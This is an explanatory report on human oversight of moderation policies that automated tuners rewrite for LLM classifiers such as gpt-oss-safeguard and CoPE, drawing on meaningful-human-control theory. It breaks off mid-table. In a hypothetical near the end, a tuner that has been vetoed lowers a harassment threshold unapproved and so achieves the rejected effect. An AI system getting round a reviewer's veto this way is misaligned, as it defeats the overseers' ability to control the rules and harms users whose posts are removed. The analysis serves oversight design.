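# Human oversight of content moderation rules that are tuned by automated systems

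## How classifiers apply written rules and how software rewrites them

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages, images and videos an online service allows, and what to do about the rest. The term now also covers screening what people type into an AI model and what the model produces in reply. There is too much of this material for people to review it all, so services rely on classifiers, which are programs that label each item as, for example, "violating" or "permitted". The moderation policy is the set of rules for what content is allowed. It includes public rules and more detailed internal ones that users often cannot read.

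Until recently, most classifiers were trained on labelled examples, and only the people who labelled them used the written policy. Many newer classifiers are large language models that receive the policy along with each item. Editing one sentence of the policy can then change thousands of decisions within hours, and companies have begun to let software propose, test and sometimes install such edits. Human oversight therefore has to cover the rules as well as individual decisions, which means someone has to decide what the rules say and know what a change to them will do.

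Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation, and other technology companies are moving in the same direction, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board, which rules on Meta's moderation decisions, says the models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages that current systems serve badly. It also lists bias, invented content, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language among the risks. Google researchers found that, besides detecting violations, the models are used in labelling training data, in review and appeals, and in auditing the moderation systems themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026).

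### From a public rule to an action on a post

A short public rule might tell a service's users not to promote dangerous stunts. Most people would understand it, but two reviewers could still disagree about a news report on a stunt that killed someone, or a joke about it. The operator, meaning whoever runs the classifier on a service, therefore needs an enforcement text, the detailed version that the classifier or the people who label its training data work from. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* that such texts resemble legal codes because large platforms give frontline reviewers almost no discretion, so the policy writers try to settle each borderline case beforehand.

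The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, from OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, contains a full sample policy on dangerous activities and viral challenges in content for teenagers. The policy defines terms such as "glorification" and "facilitation" and then numbers the cases. A message that urges someone to join in because everyone at school is doing it violates the policy as social pressure, but a question about why a challenge is dangerous does not. OpenAI released a set of such policies, already written as prompts, with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The user guide advises policy writers to settle questions that the public rule left open by including instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few borderline examples, by avoiding words like "usually", and by stating which rule takes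 precedence when two conflict.

The classifier then applies the text to an item. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this step as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy. The operator treats the content as a violation if that probability exceeds a threshold. The operator may then remove the post, show it to fewer people, send it to a human reviewer or, if the classifier screens requests to an AI model, block the request. The same label can lead to any of these actions, so a complete account of a rule has to include the action the operator attaches to it.

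### Learning from examples and reading the policy

To build a traditional classifier, people label thousands of items according to a policy, and the program learns from the labels what the violating items have in common. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. When the policy changes, people must relabel the data and engineers must retrain the model. Willner (2026) writes in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that the relabelling alone took weeks or months.

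A policy-reading classifier receives the enforcement text with each item and labels the item according to that text, so people can edit the text without retraining the classifier.

Editing a written policy changes some classifiers' verdicts more reliably than others'. *LPG* (2026) reports a test of guardrail models, the classifiers that screen an AI model's traffic. The researchers took items that violated a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, whose developers trained it specially for this kind of task, switched only 36% of the time. Otherwise, the models kept flagging content that no remaining rule prohibited. The card for a smaller classifier from the company Musubi Labs (Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*) describes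 the same weakness. It states that the model decides mostly from the content and that users should not expect an edit to one clause to change the verdict reliably.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model takes a policy and an item, which can be a user's message, a model's reply or a whole chat, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. An operator can ask for just a 0 or 1, for the number of the violated rule, or for a short rationale as well. The model is an open counterpart of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses to screen the output of its own products, including its image generator and the video model Sora 2.

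CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) comes from Zentropi, a company founded by Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner. The first version has 9 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a text and returns 1 or 0, with no explanation. To train it, the developers wrote policies on the same subject that ranged from permissive to very strict, then repeatedly gave the model the same posts with different correct labels under different policies. Because the right answer depended on the policy text, a model that had only learned what hate speech tends to look like would fail.

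Zentropi reports precision, recall and F1 for CoPE, while OpenAI reports only the last of these for gpt-oss-safeguard. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. On harassment, Chakrabarti and colleagues measured a precision of 100% and a recall of 17% for OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. Given 100 harassing posts among many harmless ones, a classifier with those figures flags 17 of the 100 and nothing else. It makes no false removals, meaning permitted content treated as a violation, but it leaves 83 harassing posts up. Its F1 is about 30%. On the same test, CoPE had a precision of 69% and a recall of 78%, for an F1 of 73%. At those rates it catches 78 of the 100 harassing posts and also flags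 about 35 permitted ones. CoPE's F1 is much higher, though a service that hosts political argument might reasonably prefer results closer to GPT-4o's.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both model sizes on a public moderation set from 2022, and 79.3% and 79.9% on a set of real chatbot queries. A harder internal test supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, then a leading general model. OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model is too slow and costly to run on everything. It also warns that the written reasoning can contain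 hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. This matters more for oversight, because it means a reviewer cannot simply take the rationale as a record of why a post came down.

The first CoPE did best on hate speech, with an F1 of 91% against 87% for GPT-4o. Its successor, which Zentropi released in May 2026, averages 0.81 across seven subjects, according to Zentropi's model card, *CoPE-B-A4B*. On the same test, GPT-5.4 averages 0.78 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 0.75. The new CoPE's precision averages 0.74, so about one in four of its flags is wrong. These figures come from the developer's own policies and labels, and outside checks are scarce. ROOST, which welcomed the model, says its members lack reliable benchmarks for safety models in general. Both versions are known to work only in English, and Zentropi advises against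 using them for high-stakes decisions without review.

The new version scores 0.81 on sexual content, down from 0.95 for the old one. Zentropi says in the card that customers can fix this by creating a policy well matched to their labelled data.

### How the editing passed from people to software

The modern practice of testing a policy on a language model goes back to OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts wrote a guideline and used it to label a small gold set, a collection of examples whose labels are treated as correct. GPT-4 then read the guideline and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts asked the model for its reasoning, looked for the ambiguity in the policy and rewrote the passage, repeating the process until they were satisfied. Every edit still came from a person who had just read the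 cases behind it. OpenAI said that this process cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

Later workflows still involved people but gave them less to read. While building CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each draft policy and an automated labeller apply both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts that the two versions labelled differently, then revised the draft. They stopped when the agreement between versions, measured as F1, passed 0.9. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how engineers modify a prompt, run it against a fixed gold set and immediately get a score that guides their edits.

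Software has since taken over much of the drafting too. In January 2026 Willner told Zentropi's system that he wanted to block requests for an AI model to undress real people in photographs, and he supplied examples from X that an experimental agent had helped to find. The system produced a first solid draft in thirty minutes, and refining the edge cases took thirty more. Willner, who sells this product, reports that the result works well on those examples but says he had not tried it on a second dataset. Other systems go further in some respects. Deep Policy Research, from *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), writes a policy from web searches. TikTok's agent in *When Rules Fall Short* (2026) updates or creates policies from clusters of new videos, subject to human review.

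A tuner, the automated system that changes how a classifier applies the rules, can therefore find the errors, guess their cause, write a fix and measure whether it helped. People usually still supply the gold labels and choose the score, but labelling is becoming automated too. Help Net Security mentions a project in which three language models voted on more than 48,000 training labels for media bias.

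### The tuning loop

Computer scientists call this kind of search prompt optimisation, and most of their work on it is not about moderation. It applies here because the enforcement text of a policy-reading classifier is a prompt. The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. The steps below describe it in moderation terms, with release and the return of new errors added at the end.

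1. Run the classifier, with the current text, on one half of the gold set and collect the items it gets wrong.
2. Give a language model the text and those errors, and have it propose several revised texts.
3. Run the classifier with each revision on the other half of the gold set and compute a score, such as F1.
4. Keep the best revision if it beats the current text, and otherwise discard them all. Repeat until the budget runs out.
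5. Score the chosen text once on a sealed test, a labelled set that neither the tuner nor the policy's authors have seen.
6. Release the text, collect new errors from live content, add them to the gold set and begin again.

That evaluation used only 100 to 300 examples for the search and stopped after three rounds. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a working example of the last two steps at Pinterest, where language models label samples to estimate how much violating content is on the platform. Policy experts review the policy description given to the model. The model and prompt must reach a minimum quality on a gold set before launch, and staff repeat the check on fresh gold sets in case the policy, the content or the model has drifted.

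Steps 1 to 4 amount to a search for the text with the highest score. Adapted from *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), the goal is

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P}\; Q(P;\, G,\, M)$$

where *P* is a candidate enforcement text, *G* the gold set, *M* the classifier and *Q* the score. The tuner varies *P* and holds everything else still. Real searches also have a budget: *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) writes nearly the same formula with a cap on the number of trial runs, so the tuner returns the best text it has found, which need not be the best there is. The order of work can differ too. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) contrasts methods that test edit after edit with one that studies a large fixed record of past runs and rewrites the prompt in a single pass, and treats both as pursuing the same objective.

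Suppose a gold set holds 100 violating and 100 permitted posts. Under the current text, the classifier catches 80 of the violating posts and wrongly flags 20 of the permitted ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. The tuner then proposes a broader clause on social pressure. With it, the classifier catches 92 violating posts and wrongly flags 30 permitted ones. Precision falls to 75%, recall rises to 92% and F1 rises to 83%, and the tuner keeps the clause. A person who sees only the two F1 figures can't tell that false removals rose by half, or that at least 22 posts are flipped decisions, meaning their labels changed.

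The formula doesn't tie *P* to the public rule either. A revision wins if it scores better on *G*, whether it states the rule more clearly or merely suits the classifier. The latter can happen because even minor changes in wording or presentation can alter a model's decisions on the same content, as *Case as Judge* (2026) points out. The winning text is also specific to one *M*. Zentropi tells customers who move from the first CoPE to the second to optimise their policies again, since the best phrasing may have changed.

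### What a tuner can change

The enforcement text is the most visible thing a tuner can change, because anyone who can obtain the old and new versions can compare them line by line. The comparison cannot show the effect on decisions, since a harmless-looking rewording may flip many of them and a dramatic one may flip none.

Some systems keep their rules in a store outside the main text. *Case as Judge* proposes a system whose store consists of past cases. The program looks up cases that resemble a new item and counts the label of each sufficiently similar case as a vote. A person or program changes the policy by relabeling the cases. A reader can understand any single case, but no sentence states the rule, so working out what the store as a whole forbids requires reading a great many cases.

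A threshold is a single number that is easy to log but also easy to overlook. PolicyLM-1B gives an item a score between 0 and 1 for each category of a policy, and Baseten lists two thresholds for custom policies, 0.115 for balanced use and 0.435 for fewer false alarms. An item that scores 0.3 is a violation at the first threshold and permitted at the second, even though the policy's text is the same. Thresholds are likely to matter more as fast scoring models spread. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents a newer PolicyLM as fast enough to apply an operator's own rules to live chat.

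Training data is the hardest of the four to interpret. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes Sangfor's self-updating guardrail. Once a person has confirmed a new threat, software agents write training examples and return a retrained model. An inspector can read the examples, but the rule the model learned from them is in its parameters and can only be found by testing the model's behaviour.

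### Who builds, runs and checks the system

The developer builds the classifier or the tuner. The operator runs it on a service and chooses the policy, the thresholds and the actions. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for the company that brings its own policy, which this report calls an operator. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI is with Safety Reasoner. With open models, the two are often separate. For example, Zentropi developed CoPE-B, and engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, have installed it on their own servers as an experiment, according to the work log on Wikimedia Phabricator. When the developer and operator are separate, the people who know how the model was trained do not see the posts it labels.

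Reviewers do two jobs. A rule reviewer approves or refuses proposed changes to the text, the stored rules, a threshold or the training data, and each decision applies to every item the classifier labels afterwards. A decision reviewer decides whether the label on one flagged or appealed item should stand. Developers' advice often stresses the second job. In its card for PolicyLM-1B, for example, Baseten tells operators to send flags to review and to keep a person or a stronger model involved in bans and takedowns. But overturning a label corrects only one item, and the text that produced the mistake stays in force until someone adds the case to the gold set or refers it to a rule reviewer.

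## What makes human control of the rules meaningful

A reviewer who approves every rule change an automated tuner proposes takes part in the process but may not control it. People had the same worry earlier about weapons that select their own targets. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into that debate in a 2013 report, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Diplomats and engineers adopted the phrase before they had a detailed theory of what it meant.

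Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. That person may influence only the less important parts of a process, or may know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on. Someone with real influence can still lack control if they misjudge what the machine can do. The paper's examples are mostly weapons and cars, but its conditions are intended for autonomous systems in general, which plausibly include a tuner that rewrites moderation rules.

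### Tracking and tracing

The two conditions are adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help a stranger, yet stay indoors because their behaviour does not respond to those reasons.

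Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and would still do so if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A harassment classifier can fail in the same way. If most of the harassing posts in a gold set contain a slur, a rule that bans the slur will score well, but it will also catch people who repeat the slur to report it.

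To check for tracking, someone has to change one thing at a time, such as whether a slur is used as an insult or reported, or which policy applies to a post, and see whether the label changes. The deletion test in *LPG*, described earlier, is a check of the second kind. DynaGuard-8B mostly failed it because its labels did not track the decision to permit the content. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a threshold for how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

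They also leave open whose reasons count, provided the reasons are human. The relevant people can be designers, legislators or policy-makers, and need not include whoever is operating the system. Uncomfortably, their account implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same logic, a platform operator that tunes its harassment rules to bury criticism of itself has meaningful control of those rules.

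Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that this is too generous and that control requires a system to track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an act, whether or not they move the person in charge. The two positions disagree about the self-serving operator, but published rules can narrow the disagreement in practice. An operator that publishes a rule against harassment has told its users which reasons it means to act on, and an overseer can hold the tuner to those reasons without first settling what the operator privately wants.

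Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or running the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets both requirements, even though they are all conscientious.

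That arrangement can easily arise in moderation, where one company often builds the classifier and another runs it. Suppose neither company knows enough about the other's work. The developer's engineers know that their model often ignores an edit to a single clause, but they assume that operators test for this. The operator's head of policy, who is responsible for the rules, assumes that the model applies whatever the text says.

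Tracing does not require anyone to be watching at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of control during the crash and still be responsible for it because they chose to drink. A head of policy who switches on a tuner without checking how it works can likewise be responsible for an edit it makes months later.

### Properties that an overseer can look for

Both conditions are abstract, and an auditor can't inspect "responsiveness to reasons" directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties that people can look for in a system. The system should have an explicit boundary that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. For a tuner, this might be a written statement that it may reword clauses on spam but may not decide when a political insult becomes harassment. People and software should also have compatible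 representations of the task and of each other's limits. Their representations are incompatible if, for example, the policy team defines harassment by its effect on the target while the classifier relies mostly on tone.

The third property is that people should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations. The manager's authority gives little control without any real engagement in assessing the candidates.

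The last property is a link between people's decisions and the system's actions that an outsider can follow in both directions. Anyone making a morally significant choice should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Working back from one removed post, an investigator should be able to find the version of the enforcement text that applied, the change that introduced the relevant clause, and the person who approved that change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this property may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

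They arrived at these properties through structured discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. They did not measure whether systems with the properties cause less harm. The list is useful for finding what a system lacks, but a system with all the properties may still work badly.

### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for one act. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale from near to distant. Near reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, like the intention to brake. Distant reasons are broader and include plans, values and social norms.

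They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car responded well to near reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it did not respond to the driver's wish to arrive alive. It did not detect that the driver had stopped supervising it, so it did not slow down and pull over.

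A tuner's immediate aim is to raise the score on the gold set. The score stands in for a further goal, such as protecting people from harassment without silencing them. Suppose a gold set has 100 harassing posts and 100 permitted ones, and four of the permitted posts quote abuse that their authors received and are reporting. Under the current rule text, the classifier catches 80 harassing posts and wrongly flags 20 permitted ones, including one of the four reports. F1 is 80%. The tuner then proposes that any post containing a listed slur is a violation, regardless of who is speaking. The classifier now catches 90 harassing posts and wrongly flags 23 permitted ones, including all four reports. F1 rises to about 85%, and precision falls by less than half a percentage point.

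The tuner has done exactly what the operator asked. But suppose people post 10,000 such reports a week on the live service, and the four in the gold set are typical. The old text would remove 2,500 of them, and the new text would remove them all. The people the rule exists to protect could no longer show anyone on the service what happened to them. The score doesn't reflect this harm because these reports count as only four posts in the gold set.

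A long series of edits can produce a bad policy even when each edit would pass review. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose software agent handles her correspondence. She could reasonably have declined each meeting that the agent declines. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice, and she would never have agreed to that pattern. In the same way, an automated system that makes thirty small edits to a harassment policy could gradually make it unfair to one dialect or community. Nothing would prompt a reviewer who judges the edits one by one to notice.

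### Control over decisions and control over rules

Much of what people call human oversight concerns single decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops an individual output, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, a person changes the system so that later outputs differ, as when a designer sees accuracy slipping over many patients and retrains the model.

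A reviewer can have one of these powers without the other. In the example above, a decision reviewer may be able to restore any post but have no say over the clause about slurs. If all 7,500 additional authors appeal each week and the reviewer handles 60 cases an hour, correcting the errors takes 125 hours of work a week for as long as the clause stays in force. A rule reviewer could have prevented these errors by rejecting the clause. But a rule reviewer who wrongly approves it makes all 7,500 errors at once, probably without seeing any of the posts.

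Gaube and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. Decision reviewers often understand when a rule needs to change, because they have read the posts and know which clause is causing trouble. But the influence to change it may belong to someone who has read only the clause.

### Setting the goal and leaving the wording to software

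If reading every edit is slow, an operator may prefer to set the tuning software's goal and limits and let it word the rules. People disagree about whether an operator who does this still controls the rules.

Ordinary government is the best precedent for letting automated systems tune moderation rules. Legislators pass a statute that sets purposes and limits, an agency writes the detailed regulations, and few people conclude that the legislature has thereby lost control of the law. The theory of meaningful control is compatible with such delegation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a controller need not be close to the outcome in space or time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further, allowing that a company, a society or a state can control a system through the norms the system responds to, so more automation can go together with more human control.

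Baum and colleagues develop this idea for software agents. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes a document setting out its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values that should guide it where the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards, that person inspects the results and revises the document. They argue that checking each action instead would defeat the point of delegating. This seems to apply to a tuner that tries hundreds of phrasings in a night.

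There are two serious difficulties with this. First, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves warn that people who steer only by general plans may be holding "very loose reins", because the plans pass through processes those people don't understand. Second, an agency differs from a tuner in ways that matter to the comparison. Baum and colleagues point out that human delegates absorb the purposes behind their instructions through training and working life, and that a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Nobody can rely on this with an AI agent. Agencies in many countries must also publish drafts, hear objections and defend their rules in court, and a tuner does none of this unless an operator builds it in.

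The other difficulty is that a goal leaves much undecided. Two enforcement texts can both reach an F1 of 85%, one by removing quoted abuse and the other by removing sarcasm. If a person asks only for the highest score, the tuner's search chooses between them, perhaps on a difference of one post in the gold set, and its choice becomes the rule that applies to everyone who posts on the service.

Baum and colleagues accept much of this. They require that people can express the agent's instructions as reasons with exceptions, check its conduct against those instructions, and make revisions that reliably take effect. They conclude that operators should postpone using a system that can't meet these requirements. They also admit that documents and inspection records may end up being just for show, and claim only that their requirements make this easier to spot. Their analysis of responsibility covers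 one person supervising an agent and would need further work to cover cases where an institution is in charge. Most operators of moderation systems are institutions, so the account applies to them less directly than its example suggests.

Like legislators, people who set the goal and the limits therefore control the rules, but only to the extent that they can find out which choices the tuner made on their behalf and undo the ones they reject. This is easy when the tuner rewords a definition of spam and changes a few dozen decisions, which someone can read in an afternoon. It is much harder when a rewording also happens to determine whether people may quote abuse aimed at them.

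### Green's objection and the institutional reply

Meaningful human control assumes that people can oversee the rules effectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform the functions these policies give them. One failing is that they rely too heavily on automated advice.

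Green's second and more troubling point follows from this. A requirement that nobody can fulfil does harm because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. Officials assume a human will catch an algorithm's mistakes, so they adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected, and that human can be blamed when those systems fail. Green has made a similar criticism of a commercial classifier, the system behind Gmail's spam protection. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he observed that its human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at judging account bans anyway.

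Green's survey covers government algorithms and limits "human oversight" to judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. Rule review is a different task. A rule reviewer can in principle spend a day on one clause, which no frontline moderator can do for one post. But the reviewer has to predict how a change of wording will alter a model's behaviour across millions of posts, and reading the clause carefully is little help with that. The reviewer also loses the extra time if the operator's tuner sends forty proposals a day. Green's point about legitimacy applies fully to rule review, since "a person approves every change" is as easy to write and as reassuring as "a person reviews every decision".

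Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. He does not conclude that governments should abandon either algorithms or oversight.

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, a co-author of the paper by Baum and colleagues, agrees that the remedy lies in institutional design, but thinks a general verdict on human overseers is premature because the evidence on their biases is mixed and varies with the task and their training. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that any overseer may be incompetent or badly motivated, much as democracies use courts, fixed terms and juries as checks on people who are not fully trusted. The principles of this approach, which he calls institutionalised distrust, include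 written justification, rotating auditors, collective decisions, limits on each body's powers, a right of challenge, and transparency.

An operator could apply several of these directly to rule changes. It could bar the team whose bonus depends on the score from approving changes, give contested clauses to a panel, and let outsiders challenge the result. Laux acknowledges that rotation loses experience, that groups can amplify their members' errors, and that a panel of two is almost always too small to gain much from pooling judgments. He also cautions that the kind of evidence Green demands will be hard to produce wherever people disagree about what a fair outcome is, as they nearly always do in moderation.

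Laux answers the claim that oversight must fail because individuals are fallible. The answer is weaker against the charge of false reassurance, since a panel can approve changes with as little scrutiny as one tired employee, and its approval looks more impressive. Green's demand for evidence still applies to panels as much as to individual employees.

### Four questions for an approval process

An overseer who wants that evidence can take one recent rule change and ask four questions about it.

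1. Does a named person understand the change, including its likely effect on decisions?
2. Did that person have the information and the time to judge it?
3. Did that person have the power to refuse it?
4. Can anyone show that a refusal alters the outcome?

The first question comes from tracing, and the next two from the demand that ability and authority match responsibility. The fourth is a small test of tracking, and is probably the one organisations are least used to being asked. It rests on Liu and Xu's point that a design which stops human decisions from taking effect undermines the core of meaningful control. A low refusal rate is not enough evidence either way, because most of a good tuner's proposals may deserve approval. The evidence has to come from what happened after an actual refusal or, if there has never been one, from a drill in which someone plants a bad change.

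In a hypothetical video service, an automated tuner revises the harassment policy every weekday. Under the service's procedure, its policy manager must approve all changes to the enforcement text. At four o'clock she receives the day's roughly forty edits, with the tuner's summary and the F1 scores before and after. She has two hours to press "approve" or "reject", and the system logs her name and the time. An auditor who reads the procedure and the log finds that a trained, named person had information, a deadline and a veto, and passes the service.

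In practice, the reviewer has three minutes for each edit, even if she does nothing else. She sees the new wording but none of the posts whose labels it would change, so she can judge whether a clause reads well but has little idea what it will do. The reject button applies to the whole batch, which usually includes an urgent fix that another team is waiting for. If she hasn't acted by six o'clock, the edits go live.

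One day she does reject a batch because it contains the clause that treats every use of a slur as a violation, and the clause stays out of the text. But the tuner still has the same goal and the same gold set, and it is allowed to adjust thresholds without approval. Posts that quote abuse typically score about 0.45 for harassment, and overnight the tuner lowers the harassment threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. The log records a successful veto. But if an auditor took 500 posts that the rejected clause would have removed and checked them a week later, most would be gone.

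## Setting the tuner's goal and the limits of what it may change

The policy manager's veto failed because it removed one clause but left the tuner's goal unchanged. In the formula given earlier, software now writes the enforcement text, *P*. People make most of their remaining decisions about the rules when they set the score, *Q*, and the gold set, *G*.

Suppose two people label the same hundred posts, all of which contain a slur. One permits posts that quote abuse in order to report it, while the other marks them as violations because they still contain the slur. A tuner will tend to keep rules with an exception for quotation if it works from the first person's labels, and discard them if it works from the second's. Each person has therefore decided whether people may show others the abuse they received, without writing any policy. The choice of score also matters, since tuning for high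 recall leads to broader rules than tuning for high precision on the same labels. Choosing the labels and the score is the main policy decision left, so the policy team should make both choices, although operators often treat them as engineering.

### How Deep Policy Research writes a policy

Deep Policy Research, the agent that drafts policies from web searches, shows how little a person may need to write. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, researchers at UCLA and the advertising company Taboola gave it a one-sentence definition of each subject and access to Google Search. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then went through the agent's steps three times.

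1. Query generation: the model reads a summary of the current policy and writes web searches for whatever the policy doesn't yet cover, such as edge cases.
2. Rule extraction: from the pages that come back, the model writes short rules and copies out the passage that supports each one. It rates every rule's relevance from 0 to 10, and the agent uses the ratings to filter them.
3. Merging: the model combines rules that draw the same line and deletes those that are too general. Where rules conflict, it prefers those with several sources or better ones.
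4. Indexing: the model gives each rule a keyphrase, a clustering program sorts the keyphrases into 20 groups, and the model writes a title and summary for each group. The resulting index is the policy, and it is also the starting point for the next round of searches.

The goal of Deep Policy Research is the one-sentence definition, which steers the searches and determines which rules count as relevant. None of these steps uses F1. The researchers calculated it afterwards by giving the finished policy to a smaller model and having it label a public set of moderation examples. Deep Policy Research therefore does not optimize for the highest score, though an operator could use it to propose policy texts for a process that does.

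Using a long policy gave a higher average F1 than using a one-sentence definition alone. Across five subjects, average F1 rose from 0.752 with the definition to 0.792 with the policy when Llama 3.1 8B applied them, and from 0.810 to 0.831 when Qwen2.5 7B did. The gains were uneven. With Qwen, F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.752 for harassment but fell from 0.817 to 0.811 for hate.

In a harder comparison, the researchers took Taboola's own advertising policy, replaced one expert-written section at a time with a generated one, and had GPT-4o judge the adverts. The generated section on exploitative images scored 0.908, nearly matching the experts' 0.920, but the one on finance claims scored 0.597 against 0.833. Taking a majority vote over ten answers instead of using a single answer raised the expert-written finance section's score to 0.877 but didn't change the generated section's score. The researchers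 attribute the gap to the company's own compliance wording and disclaimers, which the finance section depends on and an agent can't find on the open web.

Reading the rules would not have revealed the problem. Three senior content reviewers rated each generated rule from 0 to 2 for its usefulness in the company's policy, and the finance rules got the highest average of the four advertising subjects, 1.69. The reviewers agreed about those rules less often than chance would predict, so the average deserves little weight. Still, experienced reviewers found the finance rules mostly clear, relevant and usable, yet the rules did only slightly better than the one-sentence definition, which scored 0.553.

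### The rule about pronouns

One rule for sexual content states that such messages often contain fewer first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me") and more second-person ones ("you"). The agent took this rule from a 2018 article in *The Daily Texan*, a student newspaper, about research that found sex offenders used "I" less and "you" more in their messages than decoys did.

That finding is about how offenders differ from decoys. The agent turned it into a claim about sexual messages in general, which the article does not support. A page of advice on contraception is full of "you" and has hardly any "I", yet the researchers' definition specifically excludes sex education. An explicit first-person story has the opposite pattern.

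The rule might still raise the score if the violating posts in a test set happen to address the reader more often than the permitted ones do, because a classifier that counts pronouns would then get a few more posts right. Nobody knows whether this happened, because the researchers measured the gain only for the whole policy. The policy made little difference on sexual content, where F1 fell by 0.006 with Llama and rose by 0.010 with Qwen. Someone would have to delete the rule and score the policy again to learn what the rule contributes. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that keeps figures for each rule and periodically removes those that hurt more than they help.

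Even if the rule scored well, a policy team would still have to be able to tell someone whose post it removed what was wrong with the post. The team couldn't justify the removal by saying the post used "you" too many times, because pronouns have nothing to do with why a service restricts sexual content.

Moderation routinely uses clues that are not violations in themselves. Spam filters, for example, look at how fast an account posts. An operator can use such clues to decide which items a person looks at first, but if they appear in an enforcement text, a classifier may treat them as part of what makes a post a violation. The generated policy on violence has a worse example, a rule that innocuous-looking idioms can contribute to desensitisation, drawn from a page that mentions "bite the bullet". A policy team could ask whether it would still want a generated rule if adding it left the score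 unchanged, a test that the rules about pronouns and idioms both fail.

### What a rise in F1 can hide

A rule can look sensible and still raise the tuner's score in a way that harms a few people. Suppose a service has 10,000 posts, of which 500 violate its harassment policy and 9,500 are permitted. Speakers of one dialect wrote 500 of the permitted posts. The tuner proposes replacing rule A with rule B.

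| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
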